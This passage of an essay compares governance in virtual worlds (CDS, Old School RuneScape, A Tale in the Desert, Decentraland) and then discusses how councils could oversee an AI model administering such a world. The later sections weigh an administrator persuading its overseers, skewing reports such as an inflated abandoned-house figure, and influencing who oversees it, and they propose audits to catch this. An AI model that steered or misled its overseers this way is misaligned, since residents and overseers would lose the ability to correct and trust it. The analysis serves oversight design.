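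A single blogger can question the operator about as effectively as an elected council with advisory power. When Linden Lab bought Blush, an AI product, some residents feared that the company would train the AI on their chat logs. *Linden Lab offers comment on acquisition of Blush AI*, a post on modemworld.me, describes how the blogger asked the company about this and eventually got an official statement. A council would have been entitled to ask the same question, perhaps before the purchase.

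No residents' body in Second Life seems to have had any power over Linden Lab beyond the right to be heard, which residents had without electing anyone. The CDS gained real authority by paying for land and governing it, which required the company's tolerance but not its agreement to each decision.

### Why it has lasted

The CDS reached its twentieth anniversary in September 2024, and by April 2026 it was on its 44th assembly. Low financial stakes have probably helped it last. Lardner pointed out in 2005 that each citizen would lose only a small investment if the worst happened. A treasurer has little reason to ruin a reputation built over many years for $8,000. But people still fought bitterly in 2006, first over the founder and then over the courts, so the low stakes explain why the money has been safe better than why the community has survived.

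The CDS's citizens are also unusual. In a doctoral thesis on virtual worlds, McKnight found that most users preferred "the comfort of submission over the burdens of self-governance". Those users can rent from a private landlord and never attend a meeting. The CDS attracts the few who want to take part, and 75 of them are enough to pay for six regions. Its survival is therefore limited evidence that self-government would work in a world that had to govern all its residents, because such a world could not count on the same enthusiasm.

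People who tire of the arguments can leave easily, and so can whole communities. In July 2009 the CDS merged with a neighbouring estate, Al Andalus, which roughly doubled its population and brought it to eleven regions. The merger ended a year later and Al Andalus moved away. A country that lost half its territory would be in crisis, but the CDS simply returned to about its earlier size. However, leaving a private estate such as Caledon is just as easy, so ease of departure cannot be what sets the CDS apart.

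Control over its own land seems the more important difference. The assembly's decisions take effect because estate managers can carry them out the same day, and elected citizens have an estate to run. At LambdaMOO, disputes eventually turned into quarrels with the wizards, since only they could act. CDS citizens mostly quarrel with each other, and they can vote out the Chancellor six months later.

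The community says it depends on laws, not leaders. Its founders had watched other groups in Second Life fall apart when the landowner left, so they designed a government that could outlive any member. Elected offices have changed hands many times since, but one account has held the title to the land since 2005, and according to the community's guide, the same resident controls it. The CDS has a written plan for replacing Erato but does not yet know whether Linden Lab will accept it.

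## Player votes that the operator promises to carry out

LambdaMOO's wizards withdrew their promise to obey residents' votes after three years, but other operators have since made similar promises. Jagex, the British company behind the fantasy game Old School RuneScape, puts most major changes to a player vote. eGenesis, a small Pittsburgh studio, let players of A Tale in the Desert pass laws for a simulated ancient Egypt. In Decentraland, a 3D world with its own cryptocurrency, people who own the currency or plots of land vote on rules and on a common treasury.

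Players in these worlds vote directly on proposed changes, so they don't have to guess what a representative did for them in a confidential meeting. But they still depend on whoever writes the question and whoever carries out the result.

### Who writes the questions in Old School RuneScape

Under Jagex's *Polling charter*, a proposal passes with more than 70% of the vote. Voters must be paying members with at least 25 hours of play and a total skill level of 300, which is the sum of a character's levels in fishing, cooking, combat and so on. In 2014, 92% of respondents to Jagex's *Old School Poll Survey* said they voted only or mainly at in-game poll booths.

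Jagex decides which questions to put to a vote and how to word them. Players send in many requests, but the charter gives them no way to force a vote. In LambdaMOO, by contrast, the wizards had to accept any petition that met their published criteria.

The company can also ask again about a proposal that failed. In 2014, 72% of voters wanted to be able to skip through conversations by pressing the space bar, according to Jagex's *Old School feature poll*, three points short of the 75% then needed. The following February, a "near miss" poll included a question on skipping dialogue, which developers had reworded beforehand, according to Jagex's *Dev Blog* (2015). The developers also reworded a question about godswords, a family of weapons, to make clear that the weapons' statistics would stay the same.

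A second vote is reasonable if players misunderstood the first one. But only Jagex can call one, so it can bring back a rejected proposal several times, while players who regret approving a proposal can't call another vote themselves.

The timing of a poll matters as much as its wording. Jagex admitted in *Polling Changes* that its polls had come to offer "an illusion of choice". Players expected to see a detailed design before voting, so developers had to finish most of the design first and had sometimes started building. By then it could be too late to use anyone's comments. Jagex now polls players on the aim and main features of new content, then holds a separate poll on important rewards once the content has passed.

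Players therefore have a say earlier but approve less of the detail. Someone who votes for a new raid, a group battle against powerful monsters, trusts Jagex to decide much of its design. They may also feel obliged to approve the rewards later, because few people would repeat a raid that gave them nothing useful.

Only some polls commit the company to act. Jagex's *Poll System Improvements* distinguishes lock-in polls, greenlight polls and casual opinion polls, and acknowledges that players could not always tell which kind they were voting in. A lock-in poll is binding in the sense used here, because Jagex promises to make whatever reaches 70%.

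### The vote on Warding

A 75% threshold lets just over a quarter of voters block a change. Players seemed fairly comfortable with that in 2014, when 55% of survey respondents wanted to keep the threshold or raise it and 45% wanted to lower it.

Jagex was less comfortable with player votes. In a *Dev Blog* (2017), it called polls an integral part of the game but described how hard it was to get other players to approve updates for smaller groups. In a follow-up *Dev Blog*, "The Poll Poll", Jagex proposed asking players whether to cut the threshold to 70%, a question that would itself need 75% to pass. The cut evidently did not go through, because the 75% threshold still applied two years later.

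In July 2019 it decided the fate of Warding, a proposed new skill for making magical armour. The poll drew 125,147 votes, which made it the largest content poll in the game's history, according to Jagex's *Warding Poll Results* (2019). Yes won 82,633 votes and no won 41,726, so 66.4% of those who took a side were in favour. Warding needed another 10,637 yes votes to pass, and the company announced the same day that it would not add the skill. (At 70% it would still have failed, by 4,419 votes.)

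This is good evidence that the polls constrain Jagex. The company had designed the skill and presumably wanted to make it, and it could have cited a majority of almost two to one, but it accepted the rule. Rejected proposals are the easiest results to honour, though, since the developers only have to stop work.

The same rule works badly for minorities. In September 2019, Jagex's *Polling PvP Updates* discussed complaints from players who enjoy fighting other players. Only one of the rewards in a recent poll on a combat minigame had passed, and these players suspected "spite voting" by people who prefer to fight monsters. Voters who never enter that minigame lose nothing by rejecting its rewards, but they may also have an honest reason to do so, since a reward earned in one part of the game can affect prices or fights in another. The ballots do not show which motive was more common.

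Pass rates therefore vary widely with the subject. In the 2014 poll that included the space bar, two questions on clan wars passed with about 87% and 86%, while another failed with 71.7%.

Jagex eventually lowered the threshold to 70%. In 2017 it had planned to let players decide this, but it seems to have simply announced the later cut. On Reddit, the Jagex employee JagexAyiza wrote that the company had wanted "to gauge community reception" before deciding on further steps, and that it might hold another vote on proposals that had narrowly failed. The cut raised the share of voters needed to block a proposal from a quarter to three tenths.

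### What Jagex changes without asking

Jagex's *Polling Charter* (2022) set out for the first time which changes go to a vote, with the stated aim of making unpolled changes easier to understand. The current version leaves out quite a lot:

- the price of membership, and of bonds, which players buy with real money, because the studio depends on both for its income
- tutorials, because the new players they serve are not allowed to vote
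- the appearance of items, characters and menus, because arguments over looks had held up new content
- seasonal events and separate game modes, except for rewards that carry over into the main game
- changes for accessibility and diversity
- bug fixes and small conveniences
- "integrity" changes, which keep the game fair

Most of these exceptions are sensible. Jagex doesn't need a week of voting to fix a broken animation, and it notes that it has reversed small changes when players objected.

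The integrity exception is different because the company expects that players would reject some of the changes it covers. The charter states that protecting the game can mean doing things that "wouldn't get majority support in a poll". Its example is the dragon spear, a weapon whose special attacks players had learned to stack. Jagex weakened the combination without a poll on the grounds that people agreed it was too powerful, though the charter does not explain who has to agree.

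I think Jagex is right to want such a power, because players who benefit from an unfair advantage can vote too, and 30% of voters could keep it in place forever. But Jagex decides when to use the power, and although it promises to keep such changes minimal, it also decides what counts as minimal. LambdaMOO's wizards had the same difficulty separating technical decisions from social ones.

Jagex no longer polls Old School RuneScape players on most decisions about money. Its *F2P Poll Now Open* (2015) announced a January 2015 vote on whether to introduce bonds together with a permanent free version of the game, but Jagex now sets the price of bonds without a vote. The monocle dispute in EVE Online was partly about a similar decision, and the players' main leverage there was cancelling their subscriptions, which Old School RuneScape's members could also do.

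### Laws in A Tale in the Desert

In A Tale in the Desert, players write the proposals. The game runs in long rounds called Tales, each of which ends with a fresh start. Desert Nomad, a guide to the game, describes three kinds of petition:

| Petition | Signatures needed | Vote needed |
|---|---|---|
| Law, binding within the territory of a house | 15 | More than 50% |
| Code of conduct, advisory | 35 | 66% |
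| Request for a new feature | 25 | A vote across all of Egypt |

An advisory code is harder to pass than a binding law, possibly because the software can enforce a law, while a code works only if most people already accept it. The developers plan to remove houses in the twelfth Tale, so these rules will change again.

In A Tale in the Desert, laws can only restrict what players do. A Wiki in the Desert's *Laws*, written for the eighth Tale, explains that a petition is invalid if it asks for something a real government could not do. For instance, a government can ban running in the street but cannot make everyone run faster. LambdaMOO's voters had no such limit and gave themselves new commands by ballot.

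When a law passed, Andrew Tepper, the game's lead developer, wrote it into the code. Players didn't have to police it, but their legislature depended on one programmer's time. Nightmare Mode's *A Strange Tale in the Cracked-dirt Desert, Part I* reports that Tepper had become inactive, the system had stalled and frustrated players had left. A law that nobody codes has the same effect as one the developer vetoes, except that its supporters get no explanation and have no decision to argue against.

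Players could also elect a Demi-Pharaoh, who could permanently ban up to seven people from the game. No other elected player in the worlds described here could personally remove someone's account. The cap gave the Demi-Pharaoh a reason to save bans for serious cases, and it limited the harm if voters chose badly. Banned players would still have needed something like LambdaMOO's arbitrators to get a hearing.

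eGenesis sometimes set the question itself. At the end of the fourth Tale in 2010, players chose which of two brothers would become Pharaoh. Ten Ton Hammer's *A Tale in the Desert 4 Coming to an End* (2010) reported that this would also settle whether the developers wrote new tests, the game's formal challenges, or new technologies for the next Tale. Players had a real choice, but eGenesis had picked both options and could live with either.

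### Decentraland's votes by wealth

Decentraland's voters belong to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). Members vote with digital tokens, and smart contracts hold the DAO's main assets. These contracts are blockchain programs that people can change only in the ways the code allows.

According to Decentraland's *DAO User Guide*, players get one vote for each unit of MANA, the local currency, 100 for each registered name and 2,000 for each plot of land. Some older items of clothing also count. Someone with two plots and a name has 4,100 votes, and someone who owns nothing has none, however often they visit. The software records everyone's holdings when a proposal opens, so nobody can change the result by buying tokens during the vote.

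The guide gives two reasons for this system. The first is that anyone can create as many blockchain addresses as they like, so one vote per address would invite fraud. This is a strong reason, and CCP requires a paid account for each vote in EVE Online because of a similar worry. The second is that people who own more have more at stake. They do have more money at stake, but an investor who never visits the world can easily outvote the people who organise events in it.

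A major proposal needs 500,000 votes in a poll, then 1 million at the draft stage and 6 million in a final vote. Only the final vote is binding, and it also needs a simple majority in favour.

According to Decentraland's *The DAO Smart Contracts*, the DAO owns the contracts that record land and names and those that set marketplace fees. Its votes also decide which names are banned, which servers are approved and which places are recommended to newcomers. Jagex's players have no such control, because Jagex owns everything they vote on.

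Since October 2024, token holders have delegated much of the routine work. *Establishing an Executive Arm to improve DAO Operations* (Zino) listed complaints including wasted grants, failed attempts to manage the treasury and poor coordination with the Decentraland Foundation, a separate organisation. Token holders approved the proposal by 11.5 million votes to 0.9 million. An elected council now hires a director and approves the budget. Token holders still control the voting rules, elect and dismiss council members, and can veto major decisions.

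The veto is hard to use. Under the rules Fehz proposed in *Veto Procedure* in September 2025, a challenger must act within 14 days of the council announcing a decision and hold at least 500,000 votes. That would take 250 plots of land or about $44,500 of MANA at its April 2026 price. The challenge then needs 6 million votes to succeed.

### Who holds the keys

After a vote passes, people with cryptographic keys have to approve the transaction before money moves or a contract changes. Until late 2025, a committee of three did this. Decentraland's *How the DAO works* describes a 24-hour delay on each of the committee's transactions, during which a Security Advisory Board of five programmers could cancel the transaction. Changes to the land contract needed signatures from at least three board members, with none opposed.

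The committee had little left to do by 2025. Jungle noted in *DAO Committee Deprecation & Replacement* that each committee member received about $2,400 a month, and that one of the committee's two accounts had paid only council and committee members over the previous year. That October, voters replaced the committee with a group of five key holders, any three of whom can act. Two come from the council, one from the security board and one from the Foundation, and the fifth is a technical specialist. The council appoints and replaces the key holders, who are supposed to carry out decisions without reinterpreting them.

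People who hold keys can still cause trouble. *Decentraland DAO* (AlGoreRhythm, 2026) listed recovering "unauthorized DAO assets held by former Committee members" among the DAO's unfinished tasks. In a first-stage poll in February 2026, voters backed removing a member of the security board, by 961,000 votes to 499,000. The poll's text, Ghost's *Removal of SAB Member*, cited a legal dispute over funds and alleged that the member had resisted decisions that voters had passed, but stated that the poll was not a finding of guilt.

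### Turnout and concentration

Fehz's proposal put 500,000 votes at a minimum of 0.5% of those that holders could cast, which implies a total of up to about 100 million. Final votes in September and October 2025 each drew around an eighth of that. Earlier stages draw much less:

| Vote | Stage | Votes cast | Approximate share of 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable thresholds, April 2025 | Draft | 1.03 million | 1% |
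| Veto procedure, September 2025 | Final | 11.6 million | 12% |
| New key holders, October 2025 | Final | 13.0 million | 13% |
| Removal of a board member, February 2026 | Poll | 1.46 million | 1.5% |
| Upkeep of spending records, April 2026 | Draft | 2.36 million | 2.4% |

GovernorMarvin's *Dynamic Voting Thresholds*, put to a vote in April 2025, argued that useful proposals often failed because too few people voted, and suggested thresholds that would change with turnout. The draft passed its 1 million threshold by about 26,000 votes, and would have fallen short without the 53,200 abstentions, which count towards the total. By June 2026 voters were considering a simpler remedy, a cut in the final threshold from 6 million to 5 million, according to MEXC's *Decentraland’s Governance Threshold Vote* (2026).

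Low attention has also weakened oversight of the DAO's spending. The team that maintained the public records lost its funding in January 2025, and MetaBeast (2026), in *Fix and Maintain the DAO's Transparency Infrastructure*, reported that nobody formally took over. Some transactions had already stopped appearing in the records in 2024, and the gap lasted until March 2026. The blockchain still recorded every payment, but most residents would not know how to look one up.

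The best study of who holds the votes is *Is DAO Governance Fostering Democracy?* (January 2025). Peña-Calvin, Duenas-Cid and Ahmed examined 2,547 proposals and 166,970 individual ballots from May 2021 to June 2024, or about 66 voters per proposal. They estimated each voter's power from the median strength of their ballots and found that 15 of the 8,272 voters held more than half of the total. The Gini coefficient was 0.98, on a scale from 0, when everyone has an equal share, to almost 1, when one person has everything.

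These large holders did not vote more often than others, and they seem to have seldom overruled smaller holders. The winning side received on average 87% of the voting power used and 76% of the individual ballots, so most proposals would probably also have passed if each voter had had one vote. Peña-Calvin and colleagues concluded that results did not appear to be imposed. But many of these votes were routine, such as the roughly one-fifth that concerned which places to recommend to visitors. People may also avoid proposing things they expect a few large holders to defeat, and the data would not show this.

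Votes can also be bought. *Roadmap Review April 2026* (2026) valued the treasury at $3.12 million and MANA at 8.9 cents each. At that price, the 6 million votes needed for a final decision would cost $534,000, and outvoting everyone who took part in October 2025 would cost about $1.16 million. A buyer could in theory buy a majority for much less than the treasury is worth and resell the tokens afterwards.

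In practice, buying so much would push up the price, and the three stages would give large holders time to notice and vote. If they did not, the key holders could refuse to pay out or the security board could step in. As a last resort, the treasury's safety therefore depends on a few people being willing to disobey a vote, even though the 2025 reform was supposed to remove the key holders' discretion to do so.

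### A vote that cannot bind the Foundation

Even a proper majority vote does not bind the Decentraland Foundation. In May 2026, AlGoreRhythm proposed that the council plan for February 2030, when a contract that releases Foundation money to the DAO ends. The contract had roughly $3 million ready for release and about $7.5 million still to come. The DAO's independent income was only about $5,000 to $6,000 a month, while average spending was $174,000, according to the treasury report.

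The proposal could order the council to hold a public meeting within 60 days and publish a plan within 120. It could only ask the Foundation to take part, because the Foundation is a separate legal entity. Code protects the DAO in one respect, because the existing contract should keep releasing money even if the Foundation dislikes the results of votes, but no vote can make the Foundation sign another contract.

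Members with token votes may also want to stop governing. In The Sandbox, a rival virtual world, the DAO's *SIP-39* proposed pausing the DAO, ending new governance initiatives and handing its administration to the company.

### Does the agenda matter more than the vote?

The three systems divide the work differently:

| | Old School RuneScape | A Tale in the Desert | Decentraland |
|---|---|---|---|
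| Who sets the question | Jagex | Mostly players, by petition | Token holders, with budgets drafted by the executive arm |
| Who carries out the answer | Jagex's developers | The game's developer | Key holders and hired staff |
| What binds the operator | Habit, reputation and fear of cancellations | The developer's word | Code for some assets, and nothing for new demands on the Foundation |

People often argue that whoever writes the question has more power than those who answer it, and Old School RuneScape is the best example. Suppose a player can currently earn 40,000 experience points an hour by mining, and Jagex wants a new mine that gives 80,000. Each voter prefers whichever rate is closer to their own ideal. If the proposal needs 70% of the vote, the deciding voter is the one 30% of the way up from the lowest ideal to the highest. If that voter's ideal is 55,000, they prefer any rate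 between 40,000 and 70,000 to no change. Jagex can therefore propose 69,000 and win, although the deciding voter would have preferred 55,000.

Under the old 75% rule, the deciding voter would have a slightly lower ideal. If that ideal was 50,000, Jagex could get no more than 60,000. A small cut in the threshold can therefore considerably benefit whoever writes the questions, so it matters that Jagex also sets the threshold.

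However, Jagex lost the vote on Warding even though it chose the subject, the wording and the date. Control of the agenda lets an operator choose among the changes that voters would accept, but not pass one that they like less than the status quo. To make such a change, the operator has to skip the vote, as Jagex did with the dragon spear. Jagex probably gets more power from keeping subjects off the ballot than from wording the questions it asks.

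The argument also depends on someone carrying out the result. Players in A Tale in the Desert could write their own laws, which gave them more control of the agenda than Jagex's players have ever had, but that control was of little use once Tepper stopped coding. Decentraland's token holders can propose almost anything, and some of their proposals pass with no votes against, but they cannot require the Foundation to reply to a letter.

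When an operator reliably does what voters decide, the remaining disagreement is about what to put to a vote. When the operator is less reliable, residents would do better to ask first who will do the work and who can refuse to do it. Old School RuneScape's players depend entirely on Jagex, yet their votes on new content have probably changed the game more than most of Decentraland's votes have changed Decentraland, because Jagex employs people to build what passes and has paying players who would notice if it didn't.

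## What this suggests for people who would oversee a model-run world

A model-run world is a virtual world in which an AI model does the daily administration, such as enforcing rules, settling complaints and running events. People administered all the worlds described so far, so any lessons they offer for a model-run world are inferences.

### What AI models already do

Models already do parts of the job of running virtual worlds. AI Dungeon, a text game that opened in 2019, uses a language model as its game master to describe each scene and decide what happens when the player acts. Since 2023, Activision has used software called ToxMod to detect abuse in Call of Duty's voice chat, but the software only files reports, and the company decides on penalties. In May 2025, Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to Fortnite, with lines generated by Google's Gemini model, and players soon got the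 character to swear.

Aura Guidance, an AI tool that answers new players' questions, has been live in EVE Online since February 2026. According to EVE Online's *EVE Evolved* (2026), developers analysed 5.8 million messages from a channel where players help newcomers, and found 706,000 genuine questions. The most common one came up only 176 times, so a page of standard answers would have helped very few people. The developers instead stored tens of thousands of players' questions and answers, and the tool builds its replies from the closest matches. When it finds no good match, it sends the newcomer to the human help channel.

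The tool once invented a ship called the Albatross. The company is giving the tool to a randomly chosen group of new players and will shut it down if they do not keep playing longer than new players without it. This tests whether the tool is good for business, but not whether its answers are right, and new players will have trouble spotting wrong ones. The company asked players for feedback on its forums and Discord server, and did not mention the Council of Stellar Management.

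### DeepMind's research in EVE

In May 2026 the chief executive announced a research partnership with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in *A New Era* (Hilmar, 2026). He promised that the first research would use offline copies of EVE with no connection to the live server. DeepMind wants to study agents that plan over months, remember what happened long ago and deal with many others at once. According to *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026), the research would move from the offline copies to EVE Frontier, where people and agents would share a world. DeepMind would consider EVE Online itself only when "capabilities are mature".

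These agents play in virtual worlds rather than administer them. DeepMind's SIMA 2 plays games such as No Man's Sky and Valheim as a person would, by viewing the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. Moufarek and Bolton describe AI characters that adapt to players and automated testing of new content as possible later uses for such agents.

SIMA 2 would have trouble remembering its past rulings if it administered a world. Scarr (2026), in *EVE Online Puts the Hardest Part of “Living Games” to the Test*, notes that it has a short memory because it considers only a limited amount of material at once in order to respond quickly. LambdaMOO's arbitrators treated similar cases differently because they did not have to follow earlier decisions, and a model that could not recall last month's ruling would do the same. But a model judging disputes does not need to respond within a second, so it could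 search a written record of past cases first.

It is unclear whether Fenris consulted the council about the research. Neither announcement mentions the council, but as with the sale of the company, that is weak evidence either way. Rock Paper Shotgun reported that the partnership had drawn no significant backlash and that the plans for EVE were still vague. Players had little to object to yet, since an offline copy takes nothing away from anyone.

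The more important decision will be whether the agents are mature enough for the live game. Moufarek and Bolton do not say who will decide, but it will presumably be the two companies. The promise of no layoffs in the same May post lasted only six months, so players have reason to want more than a statement of intent. A vote on that one decision would give the council real power, but it would be a departure for Fenris Creations, whose website describes the council as a "player advocacy group". Pétursson told Edge (2026) that he expects the research to produce published papers, which would at least give players some evidence to argue from.

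### Cheap labour under the same owner

LambdaMOO's wizards found it a burden to carry out residents' proposals, and proposals in A Tale in the Desert and EVE Online had to wait because programmers were scarce. A model that writes code would remove most of this difficulty, because it could draft the code for a new law within minutes and test it on a copy of the world.

A model could also make the wording of proposals clearer. For LambdaMOO's petition on removing annoying guests, a model could have built one version where residents counted as experienced after three months and another where they did so after a year, and residents could have tried both before voting. But no trial would cover every case, so someone would still have to decide what the law meant in situations nobody had foreseen. If the model decided, residents would have the same quarrel with it that they had with the wizards.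 Abuse would not wear the model down as it did the wizards, but it might well wear down the employees supervising the model.

Abundant programming labour would also make operators easier to judge. When programmers are scarce, residents cannot tell whether a proposal has stalled because the company lacks time or because it dislikes the idea. If the work took only an afternoon, a year's delay would suggest much more strongly that the company did not want to do it.

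However, in a model-run world, the company above the model has the power to carry out decisions and to undo them. It writes the model's instructions, pays for its computers and can replace it. A council that won over the model would be in the same position as one that won over a sympathetic developer, whose managers can overrule the developer the same evening. Putting a charter of residents' rights into the model's instructions would not help for long in a serious dispute, because the company could delete it.

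Two companies may share this control. Aura Guidance runs on Gemini, according to Moufarek and Bolton, so Fenris operates the tool and Google makes the model. If a supplier replaced the model with a newer one, the administrator might start interpreting the same rules differently. A council would then be bargaining with a studio that could not give it what it wanted.

A single altered instruction could also bias every ruling in a model-run world on the same day, whereas a corrupt human moderator can favour some friends. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes how, in May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions.

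Residents would therefore still need money, legal title or servers of their own. A backup copy of the world would also help, as would a model they could download and run themselves. EVE Frontier goes a small way in this direction. Edge reports that outsiders can add features to it without the studio's permission, and that a recent programming contest produced 128 projects. But the studio still runs the game those features depend on.

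### Advice and the company's income

An operator is most likely to follow advice when ignoring it would be expensive, as it was for CCP in 2011. One dispute is weak evidence, but the reasoning is simple enough to apply elsewhere.

A model could weaken residents' position by making the world cheaper to run. Suppose a company takes $1 million a month from subscribers and spends $900,000, of which $400,000 goes on moderators, support staff and event organisers. If 15% of subscribers leave in protest, the company runs at a loss of $50,000 a month and has to respond. If a model did the staff's work for $50,000, the company would still make a profit of $300,000 a month after the same protest. The $150,000 in lost monthly revenue would give it a reason to listen, but it could afford to wait for the protest to fade.

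Protesters also need somewhere to meet. The crowd at EVE's statue in 2011 slowed the servers. A model whose job includes keeping the servers running would have a technical reason to disperse such a crowd, even if no one had told it to suppress a protest. Residents would be wise to keep a forum or chat server that neither the model nor the company controls.

### What the overseers can find out

EVE's council members get most of their information from the company and can share little of it with voters. In a model-run world, the company might depend on the model for its information. Employees who no longer handle complaints would learn about harassment from the model's summary, and if the model had misjudged which complaints were serious, the summary would contain the same mistake.

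Overseers can reduce this dependence by choosing records at random themselves and reading the originals. They could also test the model. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot can persuade people covertly only through what it writes, so independent auditors could catch it giving different, more politicised answers to the same prompts. They used a related method in their own experiment, replaying participants' earlier conversations through an altered chatbot to estimate how often it would raise a subject.

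A council could keep 200 old disputes and put them to the model administrator every month, sometimes swapping the names of the alliances involved. If the verdict changed with the names, members would have evidence of favouritism that did not rely on the model's own explanation of its rulings. The method works only for decisions based on a written record. A ruling that depended on where people were standing in a crowded room would be hard to replay. The model might also recognise the old cases.

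Some of these checks would also require reading residents' private messages. EVE Online's developers have tools for reviewing past conversations with Aura Guidance, and they use smaller models to flag invented answers. Residents might reasonably prefer that the company keep reviewing conversations itself rather than let seven elected players read their questions, so a council would need strict rules about whose conversations it could open.

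A model could quickly remove developers' names from the record of the council's meetings, so the company would have less reason to keep the record secret once a change is live. The company could publish the edited record the same day, and voters could then see which members had argued for them. Members should compare the edited record with the original before it is published, because the model might have left out something that matters.

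### Who writes the proposals

A company that chooses the questions, as Jagex does, gains from knowing exactly what voters will accept. In the earlier mining example, Jagex could pass any rate below 70,000 experience points an hour because it knew that the deciding voter's ideal rate was 55,000. If it knew only that the ideal rate was between 50,000 and 60,000, it would have to propose less than 60,000 to be sure of winning.

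An administrator that had watched everyone play and read their complaints might estimate that figure very accurately. Votes would then still stop unpopular changes, but they would leave voters with less of the benefit. Jagex's defeat over Warding suggests that its designers could not estimate it reliably in 2019.

The same model could help residents write proposals. Designing new content takes developers' time, which is one reason for a company to limit the questions it puts to a vote. If design took much less time, a council could put a tested alternative on the ballot beside the company's version. LambdaMOO's experience suggests that this would help only somewhat, because unclear drafting was only one reason its ballots failed.

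A council should also limit how soon a rejected proposal can return. Jagex's staff have to do some work to repeat a poll, but a model could easily bring back a slightly different version every week until opponents missed a vote.

### Can the administrator persuade its overseers?

An administrator that talks to residents every day might also change what they want. The two most relevant 2026 studies reach quite different results, largely because their participants were in different situations.

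*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Forty-three of the debaters later practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, but they still moved people 4.1 points less than it did. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

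The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner had made things up.

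Velez and colleagues studied ordinary use by recruiting 3,160 people to a chatbot of their own. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally. After eight weeks, these users' views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of change relative to how much people's views differ. A single open argument with a chatbot moved another group's views by 0.36 standard deviations. On a simple question of support for a monthly payment, the first group shifted by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, and the second by about 21.

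The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users assigned to it never encountered the subject. Users who gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded, so rarity does not fully explain its limited effect. Users also found the altered chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. The study covered one issue that few people feel strongly about, and the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, so a company that trained a model to persuade might produce a more persuasive one.

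Council members discussing a rule with the model that proposed it would be in much the same position as the people in Hackenburg's experiments, because they have to have the conversation and the topic is fixed. Ordinary residents are closer to Velez's users, but the model would find openings more easily, since anyone who complains about a rule has already raised the subject. Neither team studied conversations with a system that could delete a participant's house. People might defer to such a system, or trust it less.

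Hackenburg's results suggest a simple precaution: limit the model to one short written case and slow replies. That would remove its advantage over a good human advocate, but it could still persuade people. A waiting period would help less than it might seem, because few councils can wait long enough for the effect to fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with a favourable chatbot, and the users kept about 60% of the shift after three weeks.

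A council could also have a second model argue the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that when both sides use the best systems, power may pass to the companies that decide what their models will argue for. The second model should therefore come from a company with no stake in the world.

### Tired volunteers and organised voters

LambdaMOO and the Confederation of Democratic Simulators (CDS) both relied on unpaid enthusiasts, and LambdaMOO's tended to burn out. A body with a budget might cope better. A model could sort the messages about a dispute, translate them and find similar cases. But it could also produce far more decisions than any human staff could.

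Suppose seven council members each spend five hours a week checking a model that makes 2,000 moderation decisions a week. They would have about a minute for each decision if they reviewed them all, or 42 minutes each if they reviewed a random sample of 50. If the model mishandles 5% of its cases, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one mishandled case. If it mishandles one case in a thousand, the chance is only 5%. Sampling can therefore catch the model's common errors but will usually miss rare ones, so people who think the model has wronged them also need a person they can appeal to.

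AI players would complicate elections. Winning a seat on EVE's council in 2026 would take about 3,000 extra accounts, and two months' subscriptions for them would cost about $89,000 at the 2011 price. A rich alliance might find the money, but keeping that many accounts convincingly active would take an enormous number of hours. Agents that play through a keyboard and mouse, as SIMA 2 does, could do that work.

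The CDS allows one citizenship per person, which gives better protection if someone can check who people are. In a model-run world, an outside body should do this and keep the electoral roll. The model is the obvious candidate, but it would then decide who may vote for its overseers, and a mistake could remove exactly the residents it most often had trouble with.

Goonswarm and other organised minorities won seats in EVE partly because unaligned players knew little about the candidates. A model could interview a miner for five minutes and suggest which of 53 candidates to rank. The danger, again, is that the administrator would help choose its own overseers. Few people seem to ask for such advice in national politics. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September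 2026. EVE players may have more use for it, since voters usually know something about national parties, while a player may never have heard of anyone on the ballot.

### A council of seven and the abandoned houses

In a hypothetical world, 40,000 residents each pay $10 a month, and storing their houses costs the company $20,000 a month. The model reports that the owners of 40% of the houses have been away for at least 90 days, and proposes deleting those houses, which would save $8,000 a month. An elected council of seven has to respond.

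Whatever its powers, the council should check the 40% figure first. Its members pick 200 houses at random, look up when the owners last logged in and find that 50 are abandoned. That is 25%, with a margin of error of about six points, so 40% is almost certainly wrong. The model counted people as absent if they had not opened their own front doors, including some who log in every night to visit friends. The saving is closer to $5,000 a month. Five members oppose the plan and two support it, but the five would accept deletion after a year if the company keeps backup copies.

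A council with only advisory power can send its findings to the company but can't make it act on them. The company would lose its saving if 500 residents cancelled, so the members' best argument is a credible warning that this many would. They can give that warning only if residents know about the plan. If a non-disclosure agreement binds members until the deletions begin, residents will learn of the rule only when their houses are deleted. An advisory council should therefore bargain first for a date on which it can speak publicly.

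With a veto, the council wins the vote and the houses stay, but the company still wants to save money. The model might propose to cut everyone's storage by a quarter and call it a technical adjustment that needs no consent. The veto should cover any measure that destroys residents' property, whatever the company calls it. The model also needs to change only two votes, and it can talk to each opponent for as long as that person will listen. Members could agree to hear from it only when they are together, and to set a page limit on its proposals. If they block every way of saving money, the company may lose patience and take the veto away, as LambdaMOO's wizards did in 1996.

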